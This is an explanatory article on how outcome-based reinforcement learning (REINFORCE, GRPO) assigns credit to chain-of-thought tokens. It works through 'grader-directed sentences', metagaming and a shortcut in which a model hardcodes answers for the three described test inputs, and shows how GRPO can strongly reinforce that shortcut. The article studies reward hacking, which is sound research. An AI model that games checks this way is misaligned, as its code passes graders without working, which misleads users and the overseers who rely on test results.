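# How outcome-based reinforcement learning assigns credit to individual reasoning tokens

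## Outcome rewards, thought tokens and the policy gradient

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a language model writes a complete response to a task, a grader (a test suite, an answer checker or another model) scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers use the method mainly for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The score usually depends on the answer alone, but the algorithm adjusts the probability of every word in the response, including the chain of thought, so it needs a rule for dividing one score among thousands of words. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

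*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes in detail how the company trained its model R1-Zero. The prompt template told the model to reason inside one pair of tags and then answer inside another. For mathematics, the grader compared the final answer with the known one, and for programming, a compiler ran the code against test cases. The model earned a second reward, of equal weight, for using the tags. Neither reward depended on what the reasoning contained. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

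An outcome reward is a single score of this kind, given once the response is finished. For its next model, R1, DeepSeek-AI also scored the chain of thought. It added a reward for the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the right language, and for some prompts a safety model scored the whole response, including the thoughts. When a grader reads the thoughts, they can directly raise or lower the reward. Training also changes the thoughts when no grader reads them, but how this happens is harder to follow.

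### Tokens, prefixes and rollouts

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text that may be a word, part of a word or a single character. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the prefix, which is the prompt and all the tokens written so far. The software then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities, and appends it to the prefix. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. A complete response, including thoughts and answer, is called a rollout. Two rollouts from the same prompt usually differ, because a different draw early on changes the prefix for every later token.

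The probability of a whole rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These products are extremely small (about 10⁻⁹¹⁵ for 20,000 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each), so training algorithms work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A token's log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it at its prefix (about −1.6 for a probability of 0.2, and 0 for a probability of 1). The rollout's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

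Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment methods, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts a typical reasoning response at about 500 tokens for easy mathematics and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero on 32 questions per step with 16 responses to each, and capped each response at 32,768 tokens, later 65,536. If every response had reached the lower cap, the 512 scores in a step, one per response, would have covered almost 17 million tokens.

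### The update

Training aims to raise the expected reward, the average score the model would get over all the responses it might write. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from that quantity and arrive at the update in a few steps. Write *θ* for the model's parameters, *p*(*y*) for the probability of a response *y*, and *R*(*y*) for its reward:

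$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,R(y)$$

To improve *J*, the algorithm needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises *J* fastest. Nobody can sum over every possible response. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and putting this into the sum gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)$$

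The policy gradient is an average over responses, weighted by how often the model writes them, so a trainer can estimate it by having the model write some responses, scoring them and averaging. The log-probability of a response is a sum over tokens, so its gradient is too.

The grader appears in this formula only as the number *R*. The algorithm never differentiates the grader or uses any information about how it works, so the grader can be a test suite or a proof checker. For the same reason, a test suite that passes some wrong answers still yields a usable update.

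In practice the algorithm first subtracts from the reward a baseline, the score it expected. The difference is the advantage, which tells how much better or worse than expected the rollout did. For one rollout of *T* tokens the update is then

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} A\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid \text{prefix}_t), \qquad A = R - b$$

where *π* is the probability the model gives to the next token and *b* is the baseline. In words: for each token, find the change to the parameters that would make that token more likely at that prefix, multiply it by the advantage, and add up the results. A positive advantage makes the tokens of the rollout more likely, a negative one less likely. Reinforcement learning calls the rule by which a system chooses its actions its policy, hence the name policy gradient.

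The advantage *A* in this formula has no index *t*, so every token of the rollout gets the same multiplier, which is called broadcast credit. *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026) shows that with a single pass-or-fail score at the end, treating each token as a separate action gives the same gradient estimate as treating the whole response as one action. The reward arrives after the last token, so the reward still to come is the same at every token. Jang writes that rewards for single tokens would reduce the noise but are hard to specify well. For example, whether code passed its tests is a property of the whole response, so it doesn't provide a separate reward for each token.

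Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this family of updates under the name REINFORCE and proved that, on average, they move the parameters in a direction that raises the expected reward. He also reported that the version with one reward at the end of an episode learned especially slowly, which he found unsurprising because it works by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times." GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1-Zero, also spreads credit uniformly, and it takes its baseline from other responses to the same question. PPO, an earlier standard algorithm, trains a second network to estimate a separate advantage for each token.

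### Why a token near certainty hardly moves

Equal multipliers do not mean equal pushes, because the other factor in the formula, the gradient of the log-probability, differs from token to token. A choice between two continuations, A and B, is enough to show how. The network produces one raw number for each, called a logit, and a fixed formula, the softmax, converts the logits *z* into probabilities. The probability of A is

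$$p = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log p = z_A - \log\left(e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}\right)$$

Suppose the model samples A. The derivative of log *p* with respect to A's logit is 1 − *p*, where the 1 comes from the logit itself and the −*p* from the softmax normalizer. The policy gradient multiplies this by the advantage, and B's logit gets the same amount with the opposite sign. With a full vocabulary, the derivative is still 1 − *p* for the sampled token's logit, and for every other token's logit it is minus that token's probability. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) gives both derivatives.

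So a token sampled at a probability of 0.2 gets a push of 0.8. At 0.5 the push is 0.5, and at 0.999 it is 0.001, 800 times weaker than at 0.2. A token the model was almost certain to write has very little probability left to gain, and a bad score barely lowers its probability.

The same rule explains why the baseline is harmless. Take an option with a probability of 0.2. In 20% of rollouts the model samples it and its logit gets +0.8; in the other 80% the model samples something else and the logit gets −0.2. The average is 0.16 − 0.16, or zero. Multiplying all these pushes by a constant still gives an average of zero, so subtracting the expected score changes how noisy the update is but not its average. The average push on the logit depends only on how scores differ between rollouts that took the option and rollouts that did not.

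The rule describes only the direct effect on a token's logit. In a real network, all tokens share the same parameters, so an update on one token also affects others. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles with GRPO and sorted the tokens by probability. The size of the gradient was roughly proportional to 1 − *p*, as the derivation predicts. But when they updated the model only on tokens with a probability below 0.25, the high-probability tokens shifted more than when they updated on the high-probability tokens alone. Among tokens above 0.75 with a positive advantage, slightly fewer than half became more likely after a normal update. The probabilities of near-certain tokens therefore do change, but largely because of updates on other tokens.

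The 1 − *p* rule is also limited to updates on fresh rollouts. Many trainers reuse each batch several times and drop the gradient from any token whose probability has already moved too far. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that under heavy reuse this cutoff removes mostly low-probability tokens, so more probable tokens come to dominate the update.

### Sentences about the grader

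Some of the text in a chain of thought concerns the check that the response will face. A grader-directed sentence is a sentence in the chain of thought about how the response will be checked or scored. Three invented examples, all from a model at work on a programming task:

- "The tests will probably check empty input, so I should handle that case first."
- "The checker compares the output as text, so no extra spaces at the end of the line."
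- "They can only be testing the three inputs in the description, so I can return those three results directly."

The first is what a careful programmer would think, and it leads to better code. The second helps the code pass the checker but neither helps nor harms the user. The third leads to a program that passes the checker but does not work. All three can raise the chance of a reward of 1, and the formula above does not distinguish between them.

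Real models write such sentences. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya quote chains of thought about whether hidden tests will run after the model submits its code, or how a scoring program might judge whether its answer is believable. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. The term excludes cases where the task itself explains all the checking. "Grader-directed sentence" is wider in that respect, because it includes remarks about tests that the prompt has announced. Schoen and Nitishinskaya do not regard metagaming as harmful in itself.

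### One sentence, with numbers

Suppose the model has reached a certain point in its chain of thought. With probability 0.2 it now writes a grader-directed sentence, say the one about empty input, and with probability 0.8 it goes on in some other way. If it writes the sentence, it ends up passing the tests 60% of the time. If not, it passes 50% of the time. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so the average score from this point is

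$$0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.52$$

With a baseline of 0.52, every rollout that passes has an advantage of +0.48 and every rollout that fails has an advantage of −0.52, whether or not it contains the sentence.

The example simplifies by treating a whole sentence as one choice between two options, but the 1 − *p* rule makes this reasonable. Once a model has written "The tests will probably", much of the rest follows with high probability and gets only a weak push. Most of the direct push goes to the first word or two, where the model could still have continued differently. A token at such a point is called a fork token.

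The example also assumes that the sentence causes the higher pass rate, which a trainer does not know. Zhang defines credit by holding everything up to a given point fixed, letting the model take the step in one case and an alternative in the other, and comparing the average rewards. Here the difference is 0.6 − 0.5, or 10 percentage points. An ordinary training run does not make this comparison and produces only finished rollouts, each with one score.

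In 1,000 rollouts from this point, about 200 contain the sentence and 120 of those pass, while 400 of the other 800 pass. The sentence therefore appears in 23% of the passing rollouts and 17% of the failing ones. Each rollout also contains thousands of other tokens, such as algebra, false starts and remarks that change nothing, and every token receives the same +0.48 if the rollout passes or −0.52 if it fails. The tokens' contributions to the update can also be correlated. Jang points out that the variance of the summed update contains a term for every pair of tokens, so in the worst case it grows with the square of the response's length. Because all these tokens share one score, it is far from obvious which of them training will reliably make more or less likely, and whether the sentence about the tests is among them.

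## REINFORCE: one sentence followed through the update

REINFORCE is the simplest algorithm that applies the policy gradient, and GRPO and PPO are modifications of it. Its general form allows a reward *r* after every token. Each token's gradient is multiplied by the return (the sum of the rewards from that token onwards) minus a baseline.

$$\hat g = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (G_t - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid \text{prefix}_t), \qquad G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

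Earlier rewards stay out of the sum because a token cannot affect a reward that came before it. Jang points out that including them would only add noise to the update. With an outcome reward, only the last *r* can differ from zero, so the return equals the score *R* at every token and the formula reduces to broadcast credit. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove this for GRPO and call it a credit assignment failure.

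Like a constant baseline, one that differs from prefix to prefix has no effect on the average push, as long as it does not depend on which token the model samples next. At a prefix *s*:

$$\sum_x \pi_\theta(x \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_x \pi_\theta(x \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible next tokens *x* add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their sum has no gradient.

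### The push from a single rollout

In the running example, the model writes the sentence about empty input with probability 0.2, and the pass rate is 60% with the sentence and 50% without it. The push on the sentence's logit is the advantage times 0.8 if the model wrote the sentence, and the advantage times −0.2 if it did not. Either way the attempt can pass or fail, so there are four cases.

| Sentence written? | Result | Share of rollouts | Advantage | Push on the sentence's logit |
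|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Pass | 12% | +0.48 | +0.384 |
| Yes | Fail | 8% | −0.52 | −0.416 |
| No | Pass | 40% | +0.48 | −0.096 |
| No | Fail | 40% | −0.52 | +0.104 |

The sentence's logit rises in 52% of rollouts and falls in 48%. If the model writes the sentence, handles empty input correctly and then fails because of a sorting bug, the update makes the sentence less likely.

Most complaints about credit assignment concern this single-rollout update. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a model that tries several wrong approaches before it reaches the right answer, after which the update makes every one of those wrong steps more likely. He called the method "sucking supervision through a straw". The tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example of ten actions, in which one does harm and a later one makes up for it.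 *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives the example of a database query that selects the wrong column but is otherwise correct. Its other rewards are high enough that the update credits the whole query, including the wrong column.

### The average over many rollouts

Weighting the four pushes by how often they occur gives

$$0.12 \times 0.384 - 0.08 \times 0.416 - 0.40 \times 0.096 + 0.40 \times 0.104 = 0.016$$

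For a choice between two options there is a shorter way to get the same number:

$$p\,(1-p)\,(q_1 - q_0) = 0.2 \times 0.8 \times (0.6 - 0.5) = 0.016$$

Here *p* is the probability of the sentence, and *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the pass rates with and without it. This average is the sentence's expected credit, and its sign depends only on the difference in pass rates. If the model took one of Karpathy's wrong alleys 20% of the time, and passed 40% of the time when it did and 50% when it didn't, the wrong alley's expected credit would be −0.016. The update would reinforce it in each rollout that passed despite it, but would still make it rarer in the long run. Karpathy says his objection is to the noise.

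So every token in a rollout has the same multiplier, but tokens differ in their expected credit. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, define a token's credit increment as the change in the model's chance of success when it writes that token. Writing the sentence raises the chance from 0.52 to 0.60, an increment of +0.08, while continuing some other way lowers it to 0.50, an increment of −0.02. *CreditFilter* proves that the increments of all tokens in a response add up to the final score minus the chance of success at the start, which is the rollout's advantage. Broadcast credit therefore gives the sentence its own increment plus those of all the other tokens in the rollout.

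If a rollout with the sentence passes, its advantage of +0.48 is the sentence's +0.08 plus +0.40 from the tokens after it. If it fails, its advantage of −0.52 is the sentence's +0.08 plus −0.60 from the later tokens. The later tokens' contribution averages out, since 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.4 × 0.60 = 0. Tokens before the sentence contribute the same amount whether or not the model writes it, so they act like a baseline and also average out, leaving only the sentence's own +0.08.

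*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) extends the result to tasks where each token has its own reward but the trainer receives only the discounted total. That total is still enough for an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient. However, the proof requires sampling an extra full response from every step, which would take a great deal of compute for responses with thousands of steps.

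### How many rollouts it takes

The average push of 0.016 is small compared with the pushes in the table. Their standard deviation is about 0.20 per rollout. Averaging over *N* rollouts divides that by the square root of *N*, so the signal is twice the noise when

$$0.016 = 2 \times \frac{0.198}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad N \approx 610$$

Without a baseline, the average push would be the same, but the standard deviation would be 0.30 and the trainer would need about 1,450 rollouts. With 16 rollouts, the number DeepSeek-AI sampled per question for R1-Zero, the noise is three times the signal, so the average push has the right sign only about 63% of the time.

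*SPEED-RL* (2025) defines the signal-to-noise ratio of a policy gradient as the squared size of the signal divided by the variance. When the ratio is close to zero, one update is expected to bring almost no improvement. A question that the model always or never solves has a ratio of zero, because every advantage is zero. The sentence has a ratio of 0.0065 per rollout, while a signal twice as large as the noise would have a ratio of 4.

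The signal-to-noise ratio per rollout, 0.0065, is almost the same as the share of the reward's variance that comes from the choice whether to write the sentence. Zhao and colleagues call the average squared increment at a point the forking value, and they prove that the forking values along a response add up, on average, to the variance of the reward. The sentence's forking value is 0.2 × 0.08² + 0.8 × 0.02², or 0.0016, and the reward's variance is 0.52 × 0.48, or about 0.25, so the choice accounts for 0.64% of the variance. Because the share and the signal-to-noise ratio are almost the same for a choice between two options, the number of rollouts a trainer needs is about four divided by the share. The shares add up to 100%, so few choices in a response can have a large one. If a hundred choices mattered equally, each would have a 1% share and need about 400 rollouts.

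The blog post *bits per sample* compares outcome-based RL with pre-training, where the model gets a signal from every token. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information for the whole response. In the example, only about 0.005 of that bit concerns the sentence.

Even an indispensable step can also be hard to credit when success is rare. *h1* (2025) works out the signal-to-noise ratio for a task that requires every step in a chain to be right. In a long chain, the ratio for any one step is roughly the number of rollouts times the chance that the whole chain succeeds. With ten steps at 60% each, the whole chain succeeds in 0.6% of rollouts, and the formula gives about 650 rollouts before the signal for one step is twice the noise. The sentence needs about as many, even though leaving it out usually doesn't ruin the result, whereas failing at a single step does.

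### A neutral sentence

Some sentences have no effect on whether the model passes, for example "They will run this against some tests, I suppose." The model writes this sentence with probability 0.2 and passes 50% of the time with or without it. The average push is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0 = 0, but the noise is still 0.20 per rollout.

Before scaling by the learning rate, the pushes over 10,000 rollouts add up to about 160 for the useful sentence and zero for the neutral one, each give or take 20. Over 100 rollouts, they add up to about 1.6 and zero, each give or take 2, so the noise is too large to tell the two sentences apart. The neutral sentence's probability wanders up and down randomly. It wanders more slowly near 0 or 1, where the pushes are smaller, so a sentence that has become rare by chance can stay rare for a long time.

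The average is zero because sampling acts as a randomized trial. A medical trial assigns the drug at random so that the two groups do not differ in anything else. Similarly, the sampler draws one sentence or another after the same prefix, with known probabilities. If pass rates then differ, the choice of sentence caused the difference.

Comparing finished transcripts across problems can make a neutral sentence look helpful. For example, a model might attempt one easy problem and one hard problem 100 times each. On the easy one, it writes the sentence 40% of the time and passes 90% of the time. On the hard one, it writes the sentence 10% of the time and passes 10% of the time. Among rollouts with the sentence, 37 out of 50 pass, or 74%. Among the others, 63 out of 150 pass, or 42%. REINFORCE gives the sentence an average push of zero on both problems, because on each problem the pass rate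 is the same with and without it.

The same holds for remarks that come after the work is done. Suppose the model has found a correct solution and sometimes adds "That should satisfy the checker." Every rollout with the remark passes, so its advantage is positive and the update makes the remark more likely. But rollouts without the remark also pass, and each of them lowers the remark's logit a little, so the increases and decreases cancel out on average.

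In the trial, a sentence gets credit for everything that follows from writing it, including the code the model writes as a result. That credit is relative to what the model would otherwise have written. If the model learns to handle empty input without the reminder, the difference in pass rates shrinks and so does the credit.

### What can still move a neutral sentence

The first cause is chance. The neutral sentence appears in about three rollouts in a group of 16, and those three often all pass or all fail. The typical accidental push from such a group is 0.05, three times the expected push on the useful sentence.

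Shared weights are the second cause, and their effect does not average out. After an update on a token *y* at prefix *s′*, with learning rate *η*, the log-probability of a different token *x* at prefix *s* changes by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(x \mid s) \approx \eta\, A\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi(x \mid s) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid s')$$

The dot product is large when the two tokens use the same weights in the same way. A neutral remark about tests probably shares many weights with a useful remark about tests, so when training strengthens the useful one, the neutral one rises too, for as long as the useful one does. Such transfers can be large. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, updates on unlikely tokens shifted the likely tokens more than the likely tokens' own updates did. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, suggests that updates spread more easily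 along concepts the network already has. For example, an agent that already runs away from wolves can learn, after one frightening encounter with a bear, to run away from large furry animals in general.

The third cause is bias in the estimator. REINFORCE with a proper baseline is unbiased, but trainers change the update in ways that add bias. For example, dividing a rollout's update by its length gives credit to sentences that affect only the length.

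Experiments with random rewards show how much can move when the reward is uninformative. If a coin toss decides the score, every sentence is neutral, and the expected push on every token is zero. Yet as the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, against 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The review lists three competing explanations:

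- Clipping, the rule that drops the gradient from tokens whose probability has already moved too far, may introduce a bias that amplifies the model's habit of reasoning in code.
- The model may have seen the test. Given 60% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, and on a clean benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains.
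- The gains may come from the strength of the model, since some models outside the Qwen family also improved.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) repeated the experiment and found evidence against the first explanation. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and runs without clipping often improved where runs with clipping declined. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that the choice of prompts also matters. With random rewards, the same model improved on mathematics prompts, but with prompts from WildChat, a broad collection of chatbot conversations, it barely improved on MATH and declined on AMC problems.

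*Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. Whatever the explanation, a model's habits can change a lot in training without any reward for the change. So if sentences about graders become more common during a run, their expected credit is only one possible reason.

### Noise and the length of the response

The estimate of 610 rollouts does not depend on response length. If the sentence had its own logit, the standard deviation of its pushes would be 0.20 whether the response had 500 tokens or 30,000. In a real model, length matters because the sentence shares weights with all the other tokens, and each of them adds noise.

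The quadratic worst case that Jang describes is a correction, from May 2026, of something he had said in a podcast. There he had blamed the growth on treating each token as a separate action. In fact it comes from the length itself, whichever way one counts actions. Writing *S* for the gradient of a token's log-probability, the variance of the whole update is

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(R\sum_{t} S_t\Big) = \sum_{t} \mathrm{Var}(R S_t) + 2\sum_{i<j} \mathrm{Cov}(R S_i, R S_j)$$

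A response of 10,000 tokens has 10,000 terms in the first sum and almost 50 million pairs in the second. In the worst case, the pushes on all pairs tend to go in the same direction, so the second sum dominates.

The variance is probably lower than in this worst case. The average of *S* is zero after any prefix, so the gradients of two different tokens are uncorrelated, and their pushes can correlate only through the advantage they share. With a pass rate of 50% and a baseline of 0.5, the advantage is always +0.5 or −0.5. Its square is constant, so the covariances almost vanish and the variance grows in proportion to length. With a pass rate of 5% and a baseline of 0.05, the squared advantage is 0.90 for a pass and 0.0025 for a fail, so the few passing rollouts dominate the update, and tokens that jointly decide the outcome have correlated pushes.

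He, Luo and colleagues (2025) measured the growth in *VL Norm*. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer one mathematics question 128 times and compared the gradient of each response with the average gradient. In the last layer, the squared deviation from the average increased roughly in proportion to response length. Their derivation of this result ignores the covariances, but the measurement includes them. However, the measurement rests mainly on single questions and one model, and the covariances could be larger on harder questions.

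If variance is proportional to length, responses that are ten times longer need ten times as many rollouts to separate the sentence's signal from the noise in the shared weights. In Jang's worst case, they need a hundred times as many.

### Sentences that help in many tasks

In practice, the evidence for a sentence has to come from many prefixes and tasks, pooled in the shared weights, because no trainer samples 610 rollouts from one exact point in one chain of thought. This suggests that sentences that are useful everywhere have an advantage. In his essay, Turner raises the possibility that if the training tasks are varied, thoughts about reward might be reinforced by all of them, while a skill specific to mazes or sonnets is reinforced only by those tasks.

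The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose the sentence about the tests could appear in all 512 responses of an R1-Zero training step and raised the pass rate by 10 points on every question. Its signal in that step would be about 1.8 times the noise. A trick that raised the pass rate by the same amount on only one question could appear in only 16 responses, so its signal would be a third of the noise, and the question might not come up again for a long time.

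This assumes that the two help equally, and often they will not. The number of rollouts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference in pass rates. A task-specific insight that raises the pass rate from 40% to 90% needs only about 20 rollouts. General sentences often have a small or varying effect. If the sentence raises the pass rate by 10 points on one task in ten and changes nothing on the others, its average effect is one point, and it needs about 60,000 rollouts instead of 610. If it helps on some tasks and distracts on others, the updates cancel out. Pooling also assumes that "the tests" in a programming task and "the checker" in a mathematics task use the same weights, which may not be true.

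The argument favours general habits of any kind, not just thoughts about graders. Checking edge cases or rereading the question before answering is useful in many tasks too, so the updates reinforce these habits as consistently. Turner similarly cautions that varied training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. A grader-directed sentence benefits if it improves results more than the model's other general habits do.

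### Thoughts the model never writes

Turner's main claim is that a trained system does not automatically pursue reward. Reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and it can only act on what the system does. He writes that reward does not by itself produce thoughts about reward, and that the most direct way to get a reward-seeking agent is to start with one that already makes some decisions for the sake of reward. In REINFORCE, this follows from the formula, which credits only sampled tokens for their own results. When a rollout fails, the logits of all the alternatives rise slightly in proportion to their probabilities, regardless of whether they would have worked.

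A very rare sentence gets almost as little credit as one that never appears. If the model writes it once in a million rollouts, a trainer with 512 rollouts per step will sample it about once every 2,000 steps. Even without noise, a low probability grows slowly because the expected credit contains the factor *p*. In the two-option example, a sentence with a probability of 0.02% takes about a hundred times as many updates to double as one with a probability of 2%.

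Turner's example of how reward-seeking might begin is a person who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, after which the reward strengthens those thoughts. This describes the update from one sample. On average, as the neutral sentence shows, a thought that merely accompanies success gets no credit, so the thought would be strengthened only if it made the person eat more pizza. Turner partly addressed this in November 2022, when he withdrew the wording that reward reinforces the computations preceding it, saying it was not true in general for policy gradients.

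The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection to the main claim by the writer gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Part of the dispute is about which algorithms the claim covers. Since September 2023, a note in Turner's essay has limited it to methods like PPO and REINFORCE. Unlike REINFORCE, an algorithm that plans with a model of its environment can discover the value of an action it has never taken.

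Another difficulty is that the limit applies to sampled text, not to weights. A network's weights might steer it towards whatever a grader is likely to accept, even if it never mentions the grader in its text. These weights would affect the code the model writes, and if that code passed more often, the update would strengthen them. The tendency would still have to exist to some degree at the start and affect results, and it has little effect where simpler habits already earn the reward.

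The question of the first occurrence matters less for language models than for the agents Turner had in mind. He notes that he had not analysed training that starts from a pre-trained language model. Such a model has already been trained on a lot of text about tests, examiners and marking schemes, so it can produce sentences about them before reinforcement learning begins.

### How competing patterns grow and shrink

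A model at a fork usually has more than two ways to continue. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how the shares of these alternatives change during training. They trained models on three kinds of task: reaching a target number by adding and subtracting given numbers, evaluating long arithmetic expressions, and solving difficult mathematics problems. They sorted the responses into patterns, such as checking each step or only the end result. For most tasks, another language model did the sorting. To measure a pattern's success rate, they gave the model the beginning of a response in that pattern and let it finish. This is close to the randomized trial, because the experimenters, not the model, choose the pattern.

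After training, the models used the more successful patterns more often. In the number game, the base model had relied mainly on three patterns, and the trained model mostly used the best one. The success rate within a pattern often stayed about the same, so much of the improvement came from choosing better among patterns the model already had.

Chen and colleagues then analysed a simplified model in which every pattern has a fixed success rate and its own logit, and updates contain no noise. The push on a pattern's logit is its probability times its success rate minus the model's current average. For the sentence about empty input, this is 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.52), which is again 0.016. With more than two patterns, a pattern's logit rises as long as its success rate is above the average, even if it is not the best.

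Suppose there is a third option: with probability 0.05 the model writes its own tests and runs through them, and then passes 70% of the time. The grader-directed sentence still has a probability of 0.2 and a pass rate of 60%, and the remaining 75% of continuations pass half the time. The average pass rate is now 53%. The push on the sentence is 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.53) = 0.014, and the push on the better option is 0.05 × (0.70 − 0.53) = 0.0085. The sentence grows faster at first because the model writes it more often. As both options grow, the average rises, and once it passes 60% the push on the sentence turns negative.

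Chen and colleagues prove that the best pattern eventually dominates, and does so quickly if the model's average success rate is already higher than that of every other pattern. If the second-best pattern starts above the average, as the grader-directed sentence does here, training first goes through what they call an entanglement stage. Their bound on the length of this stage can grow faster than exponentially with the ratio of the combined probability of all patterns except the second-best to the probability of the best one. In their illustration of a slow case, the ratio is 6. In the three-option example it is 0.80 divided by 0.05, or 16, so a training run of ordinary length could end while the grader-directed sentence is still becoming more likely.

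## GRPO: comparing responses to the same question

The REINFORCE calculations used a baseline of 0.52, the exact chance of success at the point where the model might write the sentence. A trainer doesn't know that number, so Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) estimates a baseline by having the model answer the same question several times. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to avoid PPO's second network, which is usually about as large as the model itself and is hard to train when only the last token of a response receives a score.

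For each question, GRPO works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of *G* responses. The DeepSeekMath team used 64 per question, and DeepSeek-AI used 16 for R1-Zero.
2. The grader scores each response.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's average score from each score.
4. It divides the results by the standard deviation of the group's scores.
5. It multiplies the gradient of every token in a response by that response's number.

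Write *μ* for the average of the group's scores and *σ* for their standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from *μ*. The advantage of response *i*, with score *R*, is then

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The full algorithm also divides each response's update by its length, a step with separate effects that the formula omits.

If the scores are only 0 and 1, the advantage depends on the number of passes *k*. Each pass gets √((*G* − *k*)/*k*) and each fail gets −√(*k*/(*G* − *k*)). When four of eight responses pass, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so a pass gets +1 and a fail gets −1.

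Comparing responses to the same question removes the noise caused by differences in difficulty between questions. With a baseline of 0.5 for all questions, most responses to an easy question would have a positive advantage simply because the question is easy. On a question that the model solves 90% of the time, the average squared advantage would be 0.25. With the question's own average as the baseline, it is 0.09 before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

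### The push on a sentence from one group

Suppose all eight responses reach the same prefix, where the model writes the sentence about empty input with probability *p*. A response that contains the sentence pushes its logit by *A*(1 − *p*), and a response that goes on in some other way pushes it by −*Ap*. The total is

$$\sum_{\text{with}} A_i(1-p) \;-\; \sum_{\text{without}} A_i\,p \;=\; \sum_{\text{with}} A_i \;-\; p\sum_{\text{all}} A_i \;=\; \sum_{\text{with}} A_i$$

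The last step works because the advantages in a group add up to zero. The sentence's probability therefore cancels out, and the net push on the sentence is the sum of the advantages of the responses that contain it.

In a group with four passes and four fails, this gives:

- The sentence is in three passes and one fail: 3 − 1 = +2.
- It is in two passes and two fails: 2 − 2 = 0.
- It is in all eight responses: 4 − 4 = 0.
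- It is in none of them: also 0.

A sentence that appears in all eight responses gets no push, even if the model could not have passed without it, because the group has no response without the sentence for comparison. A habit that the model has everywhere therefore stops being reinforced, but it doesn't fade either. It gets a push only when an occasional response leaves it out. Suppose four responses pass, four fail, and seven of the eight contain the sentence. If the response without it fails, the net push is 4 − 3 = +1. If that response passes, the push is 3 − 4 = −1. Expected credit also shrinks to zero as the sentence becomes universal, because it includes the factor 1 − *p*.

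These sums are exact only at a prefix that all the responses share, such as the start of the chain of thought. Responses to the same question soon diverge, and after that each has its own prefix. The pushes then combine only through the shared weights, and they cancel only if the model treats the different prefixes alike. For example, the model might write the sentence in all eight responses, but with a probability of 0.9 in the four that pass and 0.5 in the four that fail. The pushes would add up to 4 × 0.1 − 4 × 0.5 = −1.6. Over many groups these remainders average out, because the average push at each prefix depends only on the difference in pass rates there.

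### Rare successes and rare failures

The same result is worth more in some groups than in others. For a group of eight:

| Passes in the group | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail | Push on a sentence in every pass and no fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +3.46 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +4.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +3.46 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +2.65 |

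If only one response passes, every token in it gets a multiplier of +2.65. A sentence that appears only in that response gets 2.65 times the push it would get from one pass in an evenly split group. This can strongly reinforce reasoning about the grader. On a programming task too hard for the model to solve properly, the one passing response may contain the sentence "they can only be testing the three inputs in the description" and return those three results. The other seven responses are honest attempts that failed, so the update strongly favours the shortcut.

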